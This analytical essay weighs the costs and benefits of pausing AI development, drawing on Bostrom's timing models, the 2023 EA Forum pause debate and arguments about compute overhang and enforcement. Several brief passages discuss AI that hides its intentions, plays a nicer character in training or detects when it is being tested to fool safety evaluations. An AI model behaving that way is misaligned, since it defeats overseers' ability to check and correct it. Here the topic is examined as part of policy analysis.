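| 80% | 0.14 points | 1.5 points | 2% |

For a pessimist, there is more risk to remove, and a delay has to remove less of it to be worthwhile. So someone who puts the risk at 80 percent and someone who puts it at 10 percent can disagree about a ten-year pause, even if both care only about people now alive and the pause carries none of the dangers Ngo feared.

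The risk reduction needed to justify a delay falls in proportion if AI would prevent only some deaths. If it would prevent half of them, a one-year delay would need to cut the risk by about 0.35 percentage points, and a ten-year delay by about 3.4. Slow clinical trials don't lower this threshold by themselves. Even if cures arrive ten years after the AI that finds them, delaying that AI by a year still delays the cures by a year.

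### One year at the right time

Kokotajlo thought that a one-year pause would easily be worth the delay if it came right around the arrival of AGI. He guessed that it would improve the chance of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points and provide roughly half the benefit of a ten-year pause. He called this an initial guess and "not super stable".

He added that such a pause would make sense even for the sake of an elderly relative who might otherwise die of cancer. That test is much harder to meet, because the reduction in risk each person needs depends on their chance of dying that year. If the relative has a 20 percent chance of dying within the year and p(doom) is 50 percent, the pause has to cut p(doom) by more than 12.5 percentage points to improve the relative's odds of survival.

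Barnett replied that his own p(doom) was not much higher than 10 percent, so it was hard for any measure to cut it by ten points. He found it plausible that a pause could meet the 0.7 threshold, but he was sceptical of the ways people said a pause would make AI safer. Kokotajlo asked which ways he meant and why he doubted them, but got no answer in the thread. Another commenter pointed out that the relevant number is the risk if someone builds AGI, which can be higher than overall p(doom). If a p(doom) of 10 percent includes a 50 percent chance that nobody builds AGI, the risk if someone does is 20 percent.

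Someone can accept Kokotajlo's view of timing without accepting his estimate of the size of the benefit. Suppose that p(doom) is 10 percent, that one well-timed year of delay would cut it to 7 percent, and that ten years would cut it to 4 percent, so that the first year again brings half the benefit. The share of people now alive who would survive to enjoy AI's benefits would then be 90 percent with no delay, 92.3 percent with one year, and 89.5 percent with ten years. The ten-year pause makes AI safer than the one-year pause does, but it is too long for people now alive because more of them would die before the benefits arrived.

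### People who do not exist yet

The discussion so far has counted only people now alive. In his 2003 article "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom considered how much would be lost through delay if humanity might one day settle other galaxies. He granted that the loss would be very large, especially for people who already exist, but concluded that a utilitarian who counts all future lives equally should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

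If civilisation could last a billion years, a ten-million-year delay wastes 1 percent of that time, while extinction wastes all of it. A one-year delay wastes a billionth, so to be worthwhile it only has to cut the risk of extinction by 0.0000001 percentage points. Barnett's threshold for people now alive is seven million times higher.

Barnett objected in 2023 that this conclusion depends on four assumptions, none of which he finds overwhelmingly convincing.

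1. Value grows in proportion to resources, so that settling two galaxies is twice as good as settling one.

2. Existing people are replaceable. If everyone alive died painlessly and a different civilisation carried on their work, nothing of moral importance would be lost.

3. A delay doesn't change how good the later civilisation will be.

4. A benefit in the distant future counts as much as the same benefit today.

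He thinks the evidence for the third is weak. People who worry about AI often say that human values are fragile and that a machine could easily end up with slightly different values that are much worse. If so, a million years of cultural and biological change could erase human values too.

That is a good objection to a delay of a million years, but not to the delays of one or ten years that legislators might actually impose. The objection about replaceability gives more weight to people now alive without taking any away from future people. The objection about galaxies has to reduce the value of the future enormously before it makes much practical difference. If someone values all future generations together at only ten times the present one, extinction still destroys eleven times as much as the deaths of everyone now alive, and the reduction in risk needed to justify a one-year delay falls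 from 0.7 percentage points to about 0.06.

Rejecting the fourth assumption has more effect. If each later year counts for 1 percent less than the one before, an infinite future is worth as much as a hundred years at today's value. A one-year delay then loses about 1 percent of that value, and the bar is back to roughly one percentage point. But someone born 300 years from now would count for about a twentieth as much as someone born today, which many people who care about the future would find hard to accept.

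Even a committed longtermist has a reason not to wait forever, because something other than AI might destroy civilisation first. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs this background danger against the one-time risk of launching AGI. The calculation has the same form as before, but the yearly chance of some other catastrophe replaces the yearly death rate. If that chance were 0.1 percent, a year's delay would have to cut a 10 percent AGI risk by about 0.09 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more.

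Kokotajlo complained that Barnett had criticized longtermism unfairly, since longtermism leaves room for other priorities. Barnett answered that he was a longtermist himself in that sense. It is hard to predict how much delay a longtermist of this kind would accept, because that depends on how much weight they give to each priority.

### Bostrom's case for people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) returns to the question from a "person-affecting" perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. It leaves future generations for later work. Because about 170,000 people already die every day, Bostrom prefers to compare AI development to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it, rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make.

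His first model compares only two choices, launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligent medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97 percent.

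This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit falls to 33 percent. It rises to 67 percent if life would also be twice as good.

The model also adds up years of life regardless of who gets them. Bostrom notes that *x* could stand for the expected share of people who die, rather than the chance that everyone does. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% 1,400 years each would then pass the model's test, because the average is 42 years. He does not recommend this, and his later models refine the calculation.

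### Choosing when to launch

In the next model people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. If research removes a steady proportion of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. If it is already lower than that, the model recommends launching at once. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5 percent, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch should happen at a risk of 18.6 percent.

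Under the model, a nearly one-in-five chance of killing everybody is acceptable. The recommended wait is only eight months if the starting risk is 20 percent, and about nine years if it is 50 percent. The wait is longest when research progresses moderately slowly, because the danger soon passes if progress is very fast and waiting achieves little if it is very slow.

The model's 2.5 percent annual death rate is questionable. It gives the right life expectancy, but it also implies that 2.5 percent of people now alive would die during a one-year delay, more than three times Barnett's figure. Real death rates are low for most people and climb steeply with age, but the model applies the same rate to everyone from the start, so it exaggerates the harm of a short delay.

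Using Barnett's 0.7 percent in the formula lowers the risk at launch from 18.6 percent to 5.6 percent. For a starting risk of 20 percent, the best wait grows from eight months to about twelve years. Twelve years is somewhat of an overestimate, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Still, the best wait is probably several years rather than several months, and even a starting risk of 10 percent justifies some delay.

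Bostrom then adds three complications. He discounts later years by 3 percent a year, assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, and lets each extra year matter less to a person who already has many. The last reflects how few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. The table gives his results when research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. Each row adds one complication to those above it.

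| Model | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life twice as good afterwards | launch at once | launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And diminishing value of extra years | launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

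Discounting lengthens the wait in the second row because it reduces the value of living for centuries, while the danger of dying at launch is still near in time. It can shorten the wait when life after launch would be much better, since an impatient person wants that life sooner. None of the three affects the result as much as the starting risk does.

### When the pause comes

In these models, a year of safety research is equally productive whenever it happens. Bostrom thinks researchers would learn much faster once they could study the actual system, and would make the easiest discoveries first. In his main scenarios, researchers reduce the risk at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes possible, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on.

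In the slower scenario, with 5 percent in the middle period, the first year of a pause removes 43 percent of the risk and ten years remove about 62 percent. The first year therefore provides about 69 percent of the ten-year benefit, so Bostrom's assumptions favour a short, late pause even more than Kokotajlo's guess of one half does. Both men are guessing, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Waiting until the end would have less of an advantage if researchers learned little from the finished system, or if it had learned to hide its aims from them.

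With these rates and AGI five years away, the best pause in the model once AGI is possible lasts 1.3 years if the starting risk is 50 percent and 2.2 years if it is 80 percent. If people could also speed up progress before AGI, doing so is often best in the model because they would reach the productive period sooner. Bostrom calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It gives critics of current AI rules and advocates of a future pause some common ground, since both could oppose delay now and want the power to impose it later.

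Progress against ageing would also make waiting less harmful. In the same scenario with a starting risk of 80 percent, the best pause would lengthen from 2.2 years to 7.4 if other medical advances lowered the death rate to that of healthy young adults before anyone launched AGI, and to 22 years if the discount rate were also halved. It would shorten to 1.3 years if dangerous early systems instead doubled the death rate. Bostrom gives no probability that ageing treatments will arrive without AGI, but someone who expects them soon should accept much longer delays.

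In practice, the length of a pause could depend on what testing shows. Another of his models adds safety tests that more dangerous systems fail more often. The best policy in this model is to launch early after good results and wait after bad ones. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1 percent to 11.5. A rule that blocks release until a system passes its tests is closer to this policy than a pause of fixed length, provided officials act on the results. The tests in the model are weak, however, and usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

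The best launch date also differs between people. The old and the sick have less time to wait, and people with hard lives have less to lose, so Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours an earlier launch. He rejects the view that living much beyond seventy adds little to a life, under which the same weighting would favour a later launch. One of his reasons is a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, because grandparents want to protect their grandchildren from a risky launch and grandchildren want their grandparents to live to see the cures.

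### Objections to the paper

Much of the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was about what its models leave out. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit wrote that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. A sum of healthy years of life does not count these wishes, even though they belong to people who are already alive. He also objected that the analysis leaves the decision to a planner, whereas a surgeon normally asks the patient.

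Bostrom replied that he did not endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole truth. He thought it could be part of a more complicated view, and that working out each part separately was useful. He added that an analysis of the surgery can help whoever makes the decision. This answers the complaint about the planner better than the complaint about people's wishes. A parent who would accept a shorter life to improve a child's chance of surviving does not want the policy that maximises the parent's own years.

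The commenter habryka was harsher, comparing the stance to that of a "sociopath" who would kill others to avoid dying. He argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked human extinction for a small chance of immortality. To show that people care about more than those now alive, he said he was confident that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died.

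Bostrom answered that governments spend far less on preventing climate change and storing nuclear waste than on comforts for current citizens, and often leave debts to the next generation. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked the question in its plainest form did not find human extinction uniquely bad. These replies show that most people are not strict longtermists, but habryka needed only the weaker claim that people give the future some weight. Even a modest weight makes a delay considerably easier to justify.

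Another objection was that AI might leave people worse off than dead, for instance if its owners used it to keep everyone else in servitude. The go-or-stop model leaves out this outcome. If there were a 10 percent chance of it, and it meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the 1,400 years after success would be good, the highest acceptable chance of extinction would fall from 97 percent to 77 percent. The drop is 20 points because each percentage point of this risk replaces one point of the chance of success and offsets the benefit of another.

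Some readers, including Haggstrom in *Full speed ahead*, took the paper as an argument for accelerating AI. Haggstrom finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. His reading fits the paper's advice to reach AGI quickly, but in many of the same models it is best to wait years before launch when the danger is high. Bostrom also says his analysis does not by itself support any policy, because a real pause could go wrong in ways the models leave out.

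### Growth against extinction

Economists have studied a similar choice, usually by imagining a planner who also cares about future people. In Charles Jones's "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, the planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. The best duration depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people who are already rich.

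A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose AI makes people 10 percent richer each year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. The planner can switch it off at any time and keep the wealth it has created. Let *c* be income, starting at 1, and suppose well-being is 6 + ln *c*, so each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. The planner should keep AI running as long as well-being grows by more than 1 percent a year, which stops being true after 40 years. By then the chance that AI has killed everyone is about 33 percent.

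If well-being is instead 7 − 1/*c*, it starts at the same level and at first rises just as fast with income, but it can never exceed 7. The planner should then stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of a little over 4 percent. Two people who agree about the growth and the danger could still differ by decades on how long to run AI if they disagree about how much happier more money makes people who are already rich.

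Longer lives are worth much more to this planner than greater wealth. Bostrom reports that the planner tolerates a much greater total risk in the version where AI also reduces death rates. A rich person may have little use for another car but still want another decade of life. This suggests that the case against delay depends mostly on the medical benefits, and is considerably weaker if AI will mainly make people richer.

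Other economic models treat safety as something societies buy more of as they grow richer. Jones argued in 2016 that, on this view, it can be best to restrain growth or redirect innovation towards saving lives. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, however, faster growth could shorten the period of danger, even if it raised the risk at first. He suggests that humanity is in this period now because it can already build weapons that might destroy it but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection.

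### When a rule overshoots

A rule that delays AI by a year is not worth the delay if it removes less risk than the bar for that year. The table applies this test to one hypothetical rule. In the first row, p(doom) is 10 percent, AI would prevent every death from ageing and disease, only people alive now count, and the delay comes well before AGI, when a year of research removes 5 percent of the risk. Each later row changes one of these assumptions.

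| What changes | Risk removed by the year | Bar | Overshoot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 points | 0.63 points | yes |
| p(doom) is 50% | 2.5 points | 0.35 points | no |
| p(doom) is 5% | 0.25 points | 0.67 points | yes |
| A year of research removes 10% of the risk | 1 point | 0.63 points | no |
| The delay comes just after AGI is possible, and removes 43% of the risk | 4.3 points | 0.63 points | no |
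| AI would prevent only half of deaths | 0.5 points | 0.32 points | no |
| All future people together count ten times as much as those now alive | 0.5 points | 0.06 points | no |

If Barnett gave up any one of several assumptions, he would have to change his mind about the rule in the first row. His case against a long delay that starts early is much stronger, because the harm from delay keeps growing while researchers may find less to fix each year.

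His case is strongest against rules that slow useful AI without making dangerous AI safer. A licence that delayed hospital software for a year and removed no risk would fail the test for everyone, including longtermists. The risk removed by each year of delay is therefore the most important number for judging a particular law, and it is also the one with the least evidence. If delay increases the risk, for example by giving a more careless developer the lead, the people who would accept a delay for the smallest reduction in risk have the most reason to oppose the law, because they care most about small changes in the risk of extinction.

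## Could a pause make AI more dangerous?

The calculations about delay mostly assume that waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, or at worst leaves it unchanged. Some people who take that risk seriously think a pause would raise it. If they are right, a pause would clearly do harm, because people would give up years of AI's benefits and end up with a more dangerous AI.

In September 2023, six months after the Future of Life Institute's letter, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on whether to push for a pause. EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists the essays and the replies that followed into October. Contributors included David Manheim, who works on policy for catastrophic risks; Thomas Larsen, a founder of the Center for AI Policy; Holly Elmore, who was leading protests at Meta's San Francisco office; and Rob Bensinger of MIRI. Barnett and the AI researcher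 Nora Belrose wrote against a pause.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who summarised the debate in *Pause For Thought*, wrote that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous (Alexander, 2023). Yet the organisers could not find anyone to defend the letter's six-month pause. Many participants had signed the letter, but they did so to support something longer or better timed. Most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big model, so the pause might not have stopped anything.

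The participants agreed more about what a successful pause would require. Governments would ban models trained with more computing power than GPT-4 and regulate smaller models lightly or not at all. They would track the most powerful chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that didn't join the pause.

The essay that drew the most comments was Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argues that governments are very unlikely to agree on a worldwide pause and that such a pause would do harm if they did, and she considers either objection sufficient. Most of the essay argues that alignment research is going well, that it depends on testing ideas on capable models, and that sudden jumps in AI's abilities would be dangerous. In the last part, she says she thinks a successful campaign would actually lead to a pause in the United States and some of its allies while other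 countries carry on.

### Safety research on old models

Belrose thinks alignment improves by trial and error, so researchers need good systems to experiment on. A ban on anything stronger than GPT-4 would leave them with a model that she thinks developers could already align pretty well. Before 2020, she says, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments, which she thinks achieved very little and left behind several misleading ideas. She expects a pause would bring back those conditions, and plausible but false theories would again survive because nobody could test them.

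Belrose was optimistic about the methods researchers already had. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with the connections in a child's brain. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers in whatever direction improves the model's score. Belrose argued that training would almost surely remove a secret plan to kill people, because it tends to favour the simplest way of scoring well and the plan would not help the score.

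Rafael Harth, a commenter, replied that training a model to behave nicely may only teach it to play a nicer character. He also thought she had concluded too much from the failure of the older theoretical work. If MIRI is right that alignment is extremely hard, its researchers were always likely to fail, so their failure does not show that newer methods will succeed.

Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, takes almost the opposite view of what a pause is for. He wants a long one because researchers have little idea how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, and he expects them to have very little time to find out once it exists. Belrose's approach of learning from each system before the next one arrives works only if people survive their mistakes with the system they are studying.

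Even if Belrose is right that researchers need models, a ban on stronger ones harms their work only once they have learned most of what they can from the models they have. Alexander asked a handful of alignment researchers, who told him they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4. This is weak evidence, and he wanted a broader survey, but it suggests that a short pause in 2023 would not have left researchers without useful work. A ten-year pause at the same level probably would have, at least those doing experiments.

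### Stored-up computing power

A capable model becomes cheaper to train as chips improve and researchers find more efficient methods. A ban on large training runs does not completely stop either kind of progress. When the ban ends, developers can apply all the improvements made during it at once. This unused potential is called a compute overhang.

Belrose assumes that the computing power a given sum buys will keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. It would then be 16 times greater after a ten-year pause and 256 times greater after twenty years. The danger is that developers coming out of a ten-year pause might go directly to 16 times the old level. Without the pause, they would have reached that level by the same time, but gradually, so they could have found faults at two, four and eight times the old level.

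The table shows how much more a fixed budget would buy when the pause ended. Its last column includes the effect of better training methods. Barnett cited an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result in computer vision halved about every nine months. The column relies on a guess that a pause would slow this to once every eighteen months.

| Length of pause | Better chips only | Better chips and methods |
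|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | 40 times |
| 10 years | 16 times | 1,600 times |

The overhang is therefore a serious objection to a long pause but a rather weak one to a short pause. At Belrose's rate, chips improve by about 15 percent in six months, though Alexander's summary describes even a six-month pause as ending in "one giant jump".

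Governments could also lift a long pause gradually. If they ended a ten-year pause by letting the permitted computing power double every six months, developers would catch up with the improvement in chips after two and a half years, or five doublings. Belrose objects that permitted computing power would still grow faster during those years than it would have without a pause. She also doubts that politicians would follow a careful schedule, because she expects that by then the question of when to lift the pause would be a culture-war issue with little connection to safety research.

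Manheim agreed with her that pausing temporarily and then removing every limit would make a sudden jump more likely, but he denied that anyone was proposing this. He proposed replacing the pause with permanent rules for dangerous systems. Under such rules, there might be no single day when developers could release the whole overhang.

Governments could also restrict chip research itself. Belrose noted that the main pause proposals did not, because the same kind of chip runs video games and scientific models, which makes a ban politically much harder. A halt to large training runs might still slow chip research somewhat, because chipmakers would lose some of their best customers. But a government that tried to prevent an overhang more thoroughly would have to control more of the ordinary computer industry.

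People who disagree about alignment will also disagree about how much an overhang matters. Belrose thinks almost all the risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps, because only then would people have no time to correct a mistake. She would therefore accept a policy that makes a jump more likely only if it had large benefits of another kind. Someone who expects even gradual progress to end in disaster has much less to lose by risking a jump.

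### Who stops and who carries on

A pause in a few countries would mainly restrain the people who obey it. Belrose expects the least cautious researchers to move to companies based elsewhere, perhaps by working remotely, and illegal laboratories to rent computers abroad. Governments outside the pause would invest heavily while they had a chance to get ahead. As they began to catch up, the pausing countries would face pressure to resume quickly, and ending the pause in a rush is the most likely way to release the overhang all at once.

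Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant, made a similar point about China in an email that Alexander printed. He wanted there to be few leading laboratories, on friendly terms, so that they could coordinate near the end instead of racing. A pause that let more laboratories reach the front would make coordination harder. He was less worried that Chinese laboratories had worse values or were less safe.

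Manheim accused Belrose of attacking a straw man. He had written that nobody could monitor or enforce an immediate pause, and that a company or country halting alone would give an advantage to the least responsible developers. He wanted governments to begin monitoring computing power, make clear that existing laws apply to AI, and commit to building an international regime. A global moratorium would come out of that process. (He also spoke of stopping larger and more dangerous models immediately, so it is easy to see how people misread him.)

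His essay did not reassure Belrose. She said that calling a measure a stopgap does not guarantee that anything follows it. If enough countries refused to join, the ones that had started would have to either pause with too small a coalition or give up.

Another set of invented numbers illustrates her point. Suppose a global pause would cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and a partial pause would raise it by 2. A campaign certain to produce one or the other would reduce the expected risk only if the chance of a global pause were above one in six. People who agree about how dangerous AI is could still disagree about such a campaign, because those who share Manheim's hopes for diplomacy will think the odds are better than that, and those who share Belrose's doubts will think they are much worse.

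Alexander suggests that countries could avoid a partial pause by negotiating a treaty now and signing it only if enough others agreed. Even a prediction that China will never join would then be no reason to avoid talks, unless the talks would create so much momentum that politicians signed a bad deal anyway. This is a good answer to someone who opposes diplomacy, but it does not help a campaign that asks one government to act first.

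The participants also argued about whether such a treaty could work. Gerald Monroe, a commenter, thought the history of nuclear weapons showed that powerful countries never give up a decisive technology, since they built thousands of warheads before agreeing to limits. He challenged Manheim to name one powerful, profitable or militarily useful technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. Manheim offered human cloning and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He also pointed out that far more countries would have nuclear weapons without the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

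None of these precedents is a close match. Countries that gave up CFCs could still have refrigerators, because manufacturers had a more expensive substitute, and human cloning offered no military advantage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better precedent for slowing the spread of a technology than for halting the technology itself, since the countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them. Manheim later said Monroe had persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder than he had argued, although he still did not think it was close to impossible.

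### Enforcement and tyranny

Belrose would be more worried if governments did manage to agree on a pause. She puts the chance of permanent global tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 percent if a worldwide pause worked, because she thinks enforcing it would very likely require some form of global government. She puts the risk of catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2 percent. On those figures, even a pause that removed the entire alignment risk would replace it with a much larger one.

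The conclusion depends mostly on the estimated risk of tyranny. Suppose a worldwide pause halves the risk of an AI catastrophe, and count permanent tyranny as equally bad. If the pause adds a 35 percent risk of tyranny, only someone who puts the risk of catastrophe without a pause above 70 percent should want it. If the pause adds only a 2 percent risk, that threshold falls to 4 percent.

Manheim complained that Belrose's condition, that the pause "worked", was badly underspecified. It could mean a new world body that has its own soldiers and watches every chip factory, or an ordinary treaty under which countries inspect each other. Belrose answered that she had given some weight to the ordinary treaty but thought it would probably not be enough. Manheim also objected that arms control has existed for decades without producing a world dictatorship. Alexander called the worry "silly" because,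 when global treaties fail, countries usually decline to sign them or ignore them, as they did with several climate agreements.

That record is reassuring about the risk of tyranny but not about whether a pause would hold, because the treaties that left national governments free were often the ones that governments could break. To answer both of Belrose's objections, an advocate needs an agreement strong enough to stop training runs everywhere but weak enough to leave its members sovereign. An agreement to inspect a few hundred large data centres might meet both conditions, but one to inspect every computer would not.

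### Barnett's indefinite pause

Barnett thought it important to ask whether a pause would end quickly once it began. He put the chance of a de facto indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 percent. By this he meant legal restrictions with no fixed expiry date, though not necessarily permanent, that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

He described three ways it could happen. Governments might write an indefinite ban into law out of a general fear of AI, like the fear of human cloning. They might adopt a temporary pause and keep extending it. Or they might regulate so strictly that the rules amount to a ban, as he thinks happened to American nuclear power, whose capacity has been almost flat since 1990 even though building a plant is nominally legal. Advocates who ask only for a short pause would not control which outcome they got, because people who fear for their jobs or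 prefer things as they are could take over the cause.

Barnett relied on earlier moratoria, some of which ended while others became permanent.

| Moratorium | What followed |
|---|---|
| Combining DNA from different organisms, 1974 (voluntary) | Scientists lifted it quickly |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | The US government later lifted it |
| Nuclear tests above ground, 1958 | A treaty banned them in 1963 |
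| German nuclear power, 2011 | A three-month halt became part of a plan to close every plant |
| Human cloning, various countries | The bans remain, with no clear end |

Five or six cases can't support a precise probability, which is presumably why his range is so wide. The nuclear test moratorium is also less clear-cut than it looks. It broke down in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the treaty came two years later, so a pause can collapse and still lead to a ban. The treaty also let countries keep testing underground, which made it much easier to accept than a complete halt.

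Biologists could return to their DNA experiments because they had developed precautions that most of them trusted. Barnett doubted that anyone could do the same for AI. The people who fear AI most expect a dangerous system to hide its intentions even under close examination, so good behaviour in a test would not prove that it was safe. If governments required such proof, Barnett did not expect any company to provide it within six months, and he doubted that one could do so in decades.

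Proving a model safe would take a great deal of testing. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 times under the conditions of the test. Showing at the same confidence level that it fails less than once in a million times would take about three million tests without a failure. Testers would still learn little about a deceptive model that can tell when someone is testing it.

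Governments could ask for less than proof of safety and let a developer go ahead once the estimated risk fell below some threshold. Bostrom's calculations suggest that this threshold should be above zero. A commenter told Barnett that even a 20 percent chance of becoming 80 percent sure of safety might be worth a pause of decades. But officials would have to defend whatever risk they accepted, and they would probably be unwilling to say publicly that a 2 percent chance of killing everyone is acceptable.

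Because of the overhang, each extra year of a pause increases the jump in AI capabilities that would follow, so officials have more reason to fear ending it than they had the year before. Barnett expected them to respond by extending the pause again.

### Why enforcement gets harder

A pause is easiest to enforce at the beginning, when training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, and gets harder as training becomes cheaper. Barnett used an estimate of the human brain's computing power to argue that somebody will eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ calculations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. One reader objected that this assumes researchers will find training methods as efficient as human learning. Barnett replied that he had only said this would "eventually" be possible.

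On the assumptions in the earlier table, ten years of improvements in chips would lower the cost of those calculations from $1 million to $62,500. If training methods also improved at half their usual speed, the same result would need about a hundredth as many calculations and would cost around $600. Barnett estimated that even if an international ban raised hardware costs by 1,000 percent, a decade of ordinary progress would return those costs to their original level.

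Eventually, a government that wanted to keep the pause would have to watch ordinary computers and the people who use them. Better methods often come from small experiments and published papers, so the government might also have to restrict what researchers tell each other. Barnett compared the problem with tax havens. Governments have a strong shared interest in closing them but never quite succeed, because each small country gains by defecting. A country that defected from an AI pause could gain far more. He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, though he called this uncertain. He also feared that the damage might outlast the pause, just as decades of communist rule still affect politics in eastern Germany.

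Stein-Perlman concluded that if a long pause requires totalitarianism, people and governments will almost certainly prefer to end the pause. Alexander similarly expects people who dislike AI to stop supporting a ban once it interferes with their laptops. He guessed that even drastic limits on computing power would delay AI only from about 2040 to about 2070.

If this reply is right, a police state is less likely, but the pause would end when enforcement becomes unpopular rather than when AI becomes safe. Barnett had allowed for this, saying that his argument could count against either the feasibility of an indefinite pause or its consequences, and that advocates should lower their estimate of such a pause's value either way.

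His 10 to 50 percent also refers to any pause of more than ten years, while the police state comes in only after several decades. Most of that probability may come from scenarios in which governments control large data centres for fifteen or twenty years and then give up or let the rules decay. The world would lose a good deal in those scenarios without becoming a tyranny.

### Muddling along

Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts defended a future of this kind in his October 2023 essay "Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia". According to PulseAugur's summary, *AI regulation likely to stifle progress, not cause dystopia, analysis suggests*, he argues that bans and crushing regulation have stopped progress in particular industries before, while the rest of society kept developing. He expects the same of AI, and thinks people exaggerate the harm that regulating it would do.

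His precedents are a better answer to Barnett's fear than to Belrose's. They show that a country can mostly give up a technology without secret police. But a national ban usually achieves its purpose even if other countries ignore it. A country without nuclear plants has no nuclear accidents at home. If the danger is an AI that could kill everyone, a ban in one country does little good when somebody trains the same system in another. Barnett made this point after Alexander remarked that California had managed to ban most new housing without a police state. Barnett replied that a ban on AI can't have any exceptions.

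Heninger also disagreed with people, such as Alexander, who think the world needs AI to rescue it. Alexander gave AI about a 20 percent chance of destroying the world, but thought that without it, humanity would more likely than not be in serious decline within a hundred years or dead, probably from an engineered disease. He still did not oppose every pause, because he thought a short one could make AI much safer while adding very little to the other dangers.

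The risk of tyranny also exists without a pause. In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, Wei Dai argued that AGI itself increases this risk. Another commenter, RussellThor, described a version that does not require AGI. The Soviet Union collapsed with the technology of the 1970s, but a modern dictatorship that could listen to every phone might never fall. Dai thought the economic part of this claim was pure speculation, since no country was trying to run a centrally planned economy with modern computers.

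Rudi C, who opposed the pause, answered that AGI might instead make it easier for individuals to resist a government. He expected any real pause to be selective, with governments and a few large companies continuing in secret while everyone else had to stop. Kokotajlo shared this worry but said that most pause campaigners are trying to prevent that outcome by making the pause apply to the leading companies.

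Belrose's 30 to 40 percent should therefore be compared with the risk of tyranny without a pause, which she does not estimate. If that risk were 20 percent, a pause would add 10 to 20 points by her estimate, and a p(doom) of 40 percent could be enough to justify a pause that halved the risk of catastrophe. Quintin Pope, another contributor, thought concentrated power was the greatest threat from AI. He favoured rules that help small laboratories catch up and opposed those that would leave AI to a few supposedly safer companies.

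### Pausing later, or on a condition

Many of the positions between Belrose's and Bensinger's are plans to pause at a better time. Alexander calls a short, late pause like the one Kokotajlo had in mind a "surgical pause". It begins just before AI becomes dangerous and ends before the leading developer loses its lead. If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West could pause for almost two years and still be ahead. An anonymous researcher at a large AI company argued for a related approach in "Aim for conditional pauses".

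This avoids several of Belrose's objections. Researchers would keep their models, the overhang would be small, and a single leading company could in principle do it alone. But it depends on knowing how close dangerous AI is and how large the lead is, and people may not know either. Pausing a year too early would waste most of the lead, while anyone who waits a month too long may not get another chance. Alexander admits that he is mostly urging people to be strategic, not offering a worked-out plan.

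A regulatory pause would last until governments had an agency able to judge new models. Manheim and Larsen each proposed a version. Manheim wanted an agency like the FDA that would quickly approve small models and minor new uses but examine frontier models closely. Alexander found this attractive because regulators usually err by preventing good things as well as bad ones, which is a worthwhile tradeoff if the bad thing is the end of the world.

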